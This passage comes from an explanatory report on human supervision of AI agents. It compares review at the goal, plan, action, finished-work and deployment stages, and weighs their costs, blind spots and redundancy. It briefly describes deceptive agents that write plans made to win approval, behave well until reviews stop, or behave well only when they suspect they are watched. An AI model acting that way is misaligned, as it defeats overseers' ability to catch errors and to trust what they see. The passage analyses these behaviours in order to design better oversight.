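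These averages are uncertain. Only six experiments crossed the boundary, and most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Tau also doesn't show how large the effects were, because the researchers ranked conditions by whether the differences between them were statistically significant. Results for awareness were particularly mixed. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

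Current agents choose almost all of their own actions, so the pattern might apply strongly to them. Mitchell and colleagues expect it to, and cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts also rely too heavily on agents when they work just outside their own field, such as when they program in an unfamiliar language.

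However, supervising an agent differs from the older experiments. The automation in those experiments broke down completely and people had to do the job by hand, whereas an agent often continues with a mistake that nobody has noticed, which makes lost awareness more dangerous. On the other hand, an engineer can usually pause a cloud agent for an hour and ask another AI system to explain what happened, which a pilot can't do in an emergency. Software can also do some of the detection. Anthropic's classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did.

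The direction of the effect probably carries over to agents, but the 2014 figures are not a reliable guide to its size. The loss of awareness matters most when the reviewer knows something that no software does, such as which server the accounts department needs. The company could help its engineers keep that knowledge by having the agent list the quiet servers with their past usage and letting an engineer choose which to switch off. Approving the agent's own choices takes less time but requires less thought.

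### Where the checking goes

When people supervise less at one point, they often have to check more at another. Park and colleagues found that developers who delegate more of the work concentrate their own effort on planning, have other agents do some of the reviewing, and turn repeated corrections into lasting rules. In the first 30 Reddit threads they coded, 230 passages were about updating such rules and other reusable material, more than the number about planning. One developer, tired of writing the same review comments, built an automatic check that runs before code can enter the project. Another ran separate AI reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, because a single general review produced generic advice.

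Moving supervision earlier can save time. If an engineer spends two hours, or $180, writing a check that replaces 20 minutes of approvals on each task, the company recovers the cost after six tasks. It is less clear how much time planning saves. One developer said that a tight enough plan let the agent finish in a single pass. Another said that no plan captured everything they wanted and that they noticed the gaps only when they reviewed the result. Park and colleagues did not test whether more planning reduces later correction.

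*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls the general problem the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is more useful if nobody has to watch it, but people who don't watch it depend more on permissions, records and automatic checks. Shi and DiFranzo looked for descriptions of these safeguards in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers.

| What the document describes clearly | Documents out of 63 |
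|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair harm | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 |

Many documents mentioned checkpoints, independent checks or repair without explaining how they worked. The systems may still have them, since a company may keep its safeguards private and a research paper may have another purpose. Another limitation is that only one person coded the documents. Even so, a customer who wants to know whether an agent can run unsupervised will usually find much more about what it can do than about what happens when it goes wrong.

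A detailed record can't replace a checkpoint, because it only lets people study an action after it has taken effect. The checking may then fall to somebody who never agreed to do it. At the cloud company, the accounts staff would be supervising the agent if they discovered in the last week of the quarter that their server was gone, and estimates of review time don't include that burden.

### The six points compared

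The table compares all six points, but the cost model covers only three because a decision about a goal, a world model or deployment affects many tasks at once.

| Point | Errors visible | Errors missed | Human time | Limits on capability | Dependence on an honest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Missing or careless instructions | False beliefs, slips, and goals the system learned instead | Hours at the start, then regular revision | Few; the system chooses its methods | High, unless outside software enforces the rules |
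| World model | False beliefs about anything the model covers | Whatever the model leaves out | Very high to build; regular updates | Large if the system may use only what people understand | Low with a readable model and a proof checker; high if people must infer beliefs from a network |
| Plan | Dangerous steps, wrong order, stated assumptions | Vague steps, slips, and departures from the plan | Minutes to hours per task | Moderate; reviewers may reject good but unfamiliar ideas | High, unless software holds the agent to the plan |
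| Action | The exact command and its target | Harm that builds up over many actions | High for every action; low for irreversible ones | Delay at run time; in training, fewer strategies to learn | Low for the command; high for the agent's explanation |
| Finished work | Faults in the result that somebody tests for | Silent defects, side effects, and harm already done | Grows with the amount of work | Few | Low with independent tests; high if the reviewer trusts the agent's summary |
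| Deployment | Repeated failures and excessive access | Rare failures, and behaviour that appears only in real use | High per decision; low per task | Delay or restricted access | High for tests of behaviour; low for isolation and permissions |

The best place for a reviewer depends on whether the main danger is a mistake or a misaligned system. If an honest agent has misunderstood its task, its plan will usually show the misunderstanding, but a deceptive agent can write whatever it expects the reviewer to approve. If deception reduces the share of errors visible in the plan from 50 to 5 percent, the value of plan review falls to the $45 calculated earlier. A deceptive agent without permission to delete a disk still can't delete it unless it can get around the restriction.

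The entries for people's judgement also depend on what people can see. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged completed tasks more accurately when they could see the agent's workflow as well as its chat. The benefit was clearest in two tasks where the error showed in the structure of the workflow. But in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a flowchart was the least helpful of three summaries. Showing the agent's steps therefore seems to help mainly when one of the steps looks wrong.

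### What supervision costs in speed and ability

Companies have an economic reason to check later and less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a series of steps that a person or an AI system can do. In one example with three steps, a person has the advantage on the first two and AI on the third. Giving each step to whichever has the advantage costs 35.4 units, while having AI do all three and a person check at the end costs only 15.6. Checking the middle step is never worthwhile if it is expensive enough compared with carrying out the next step.

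This reasoning fails if nobody can undo the middle step. Skipping a ten-minute check would save the company $15, but if the check would prevent even 1 percent of the expected $2,000 loss, skipping it would add $20 in expected losses.

People seem to produce more when they are interrupted less often. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who have adopted auto mode submit about 25 percent more pull requests. These users may have been more productive to begin with, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. Still, the figure gives some idea of the pressure on a company whose rivals have stopped approving each action.

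Supervision can also improve performance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. People can correct errors and supply preferences or facts that the agent lacks. This advantage may shrink as agents improve. For example, the agents that Felder and colleagues tested met all the stated requirements even without a plan.

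Supervision affects both kinds of competitiveness that Hubinger distinguishes. A readable world model mostly makes development slower and more expensive, so it is hard for a developer with close rivals to adopt. Training with MONA may make the finished system less capable, because it can't learn strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Refusing deployment reduces a developer's lead unless its rivals face the same rule. Supervising the goal harms competitiveness less, which helps explain why developers do so much of it even though its success depends on what the system learns.

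Experts from 13 countries who agreed on safety priorities in Singapore in 2026 proposed matching the point of human intervention to each action's risk, as a compromise between requiring approval for every action and requiring it for none. A company could require approval before some actions, monitor others as they happen, review routine ones in batches and have AI systems help with the checking. Singapore's government similarly advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything beyond the user's limits.

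The experts also proposed relaxing these requirements as an agent proves reliable. If the chance of a serious error in the example fell from 10 to 1 percent, plan review would still be worth $45 per task. Approving every action would lose $4.80 per task and inspecting the finished work would lose $16.50, so the company could reasonably drop both.

Relaxing the reviews would first require a lot of evidence. As with test runs before deployment, even 300 similar tasks without a serious error would barely establish that such errors occur in fewer than 1 percent of tasks. A misaligned agent could also behave well until the reviews stopped. The Singapore experts acknowledge that their recommended practices cover agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not agents that effectively pursue the wrong goals.

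### When a second point adds protection

A second review is most useful when it can catch errors that the first one misses. In the example, plan review lowers the expected loss from $2,000 to $1,400. If people then approve every action and catch errors independently of the plan review, they reduce the expected loss by another $176, using $30 of their time. Together, the two reviews are worth $731. But if they notice only errors the plan reviewer has already caught, the second review prevents no further loss and wastes $30.

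*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same argument about methods for keeping AI safe. Ten methods whose failures are perfectly correlated protect people no better than one. A less reliable method can therefore be more valuable if it fails in different cases. Suppose a first review misses 30 percent of dangerous errors. One candidate for second reviewer misses 20 percent of all dangerous errors, but 60 percent of those the first review missed. Another misses 40 percent, whether or not the first review caught them. Adding the more reliable reviewer leaves 18 percent of dangerous errors undetected, while adding the less reliable one leaves 12 percent.

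Reviews often miss the same problems because they rely on the same information. An engineer could approve the plan to switch off the quiet server, approve the command and inspect the result a week later, using the same thirty days of logs each time. None of these reviews would reveal that the accounts department needs the server. Asking that department, or checking a full year of logs, would add more protection than the second and third reviews.

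Shi and DiFranzo warn that an AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots if it uses the same model, instructions or evidence. Even a different model may rely on the same incomplete record, and so may a person who reads only the agent's summary. Park and colleagues studied developers' discussions and found that some developers have models from different companies review each other's work. This helps catch errors that only one model makes, but not errors caused by missing information that neither model was given. A reviewer also needs the power to stop the work, or its warnings may have no effect.

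| Two points | When the second adds protection | When they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and finished work | The inspector tests for harm that the specification doesn't mention | The inspector checks only what the specification asks for |
| World model and plan | A reviewer of the plan knows facts that the model lacks | Both reviewers rely on the same records |
| Plan and action | Software blocks commands that the plan doesn't list | A vague step makes almost any command look approved |
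| Finished work and deployment | Failures in real use become new tests | The system behaves well whenever it suspects that people are checking |

Adding a review can reduce protection, because people may take less care if they expect someone to check again later. Some practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed accepted plans they didn't fully understand because they expected a later check. Suppose a plan reviewer who expects a final inspection catches 30 percent of visible errors instead of 60 percent. Plan review then prevents $300 of the expected loss, and an independent final inspection prevents another $242. After subtracting $60 for review time, the two together save $482, about $100 less than careful plan review alone.

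A company can measure how much a second review adds by planting errors in a test environment and recording which review catches each one. If plan reviewers miss 16 of 40 planted errors and final inspectors find 8 of those 16, the second review catches half of what the first one misses. If the inspectors find 20 of the 40 errors but only 1 of the 16 the reviewers missed, they are mostly repeating the first review. The company would then do better to give the inspectors different evidence, or choose inspectors with different knowledge, than to have them spend longer on the same check.
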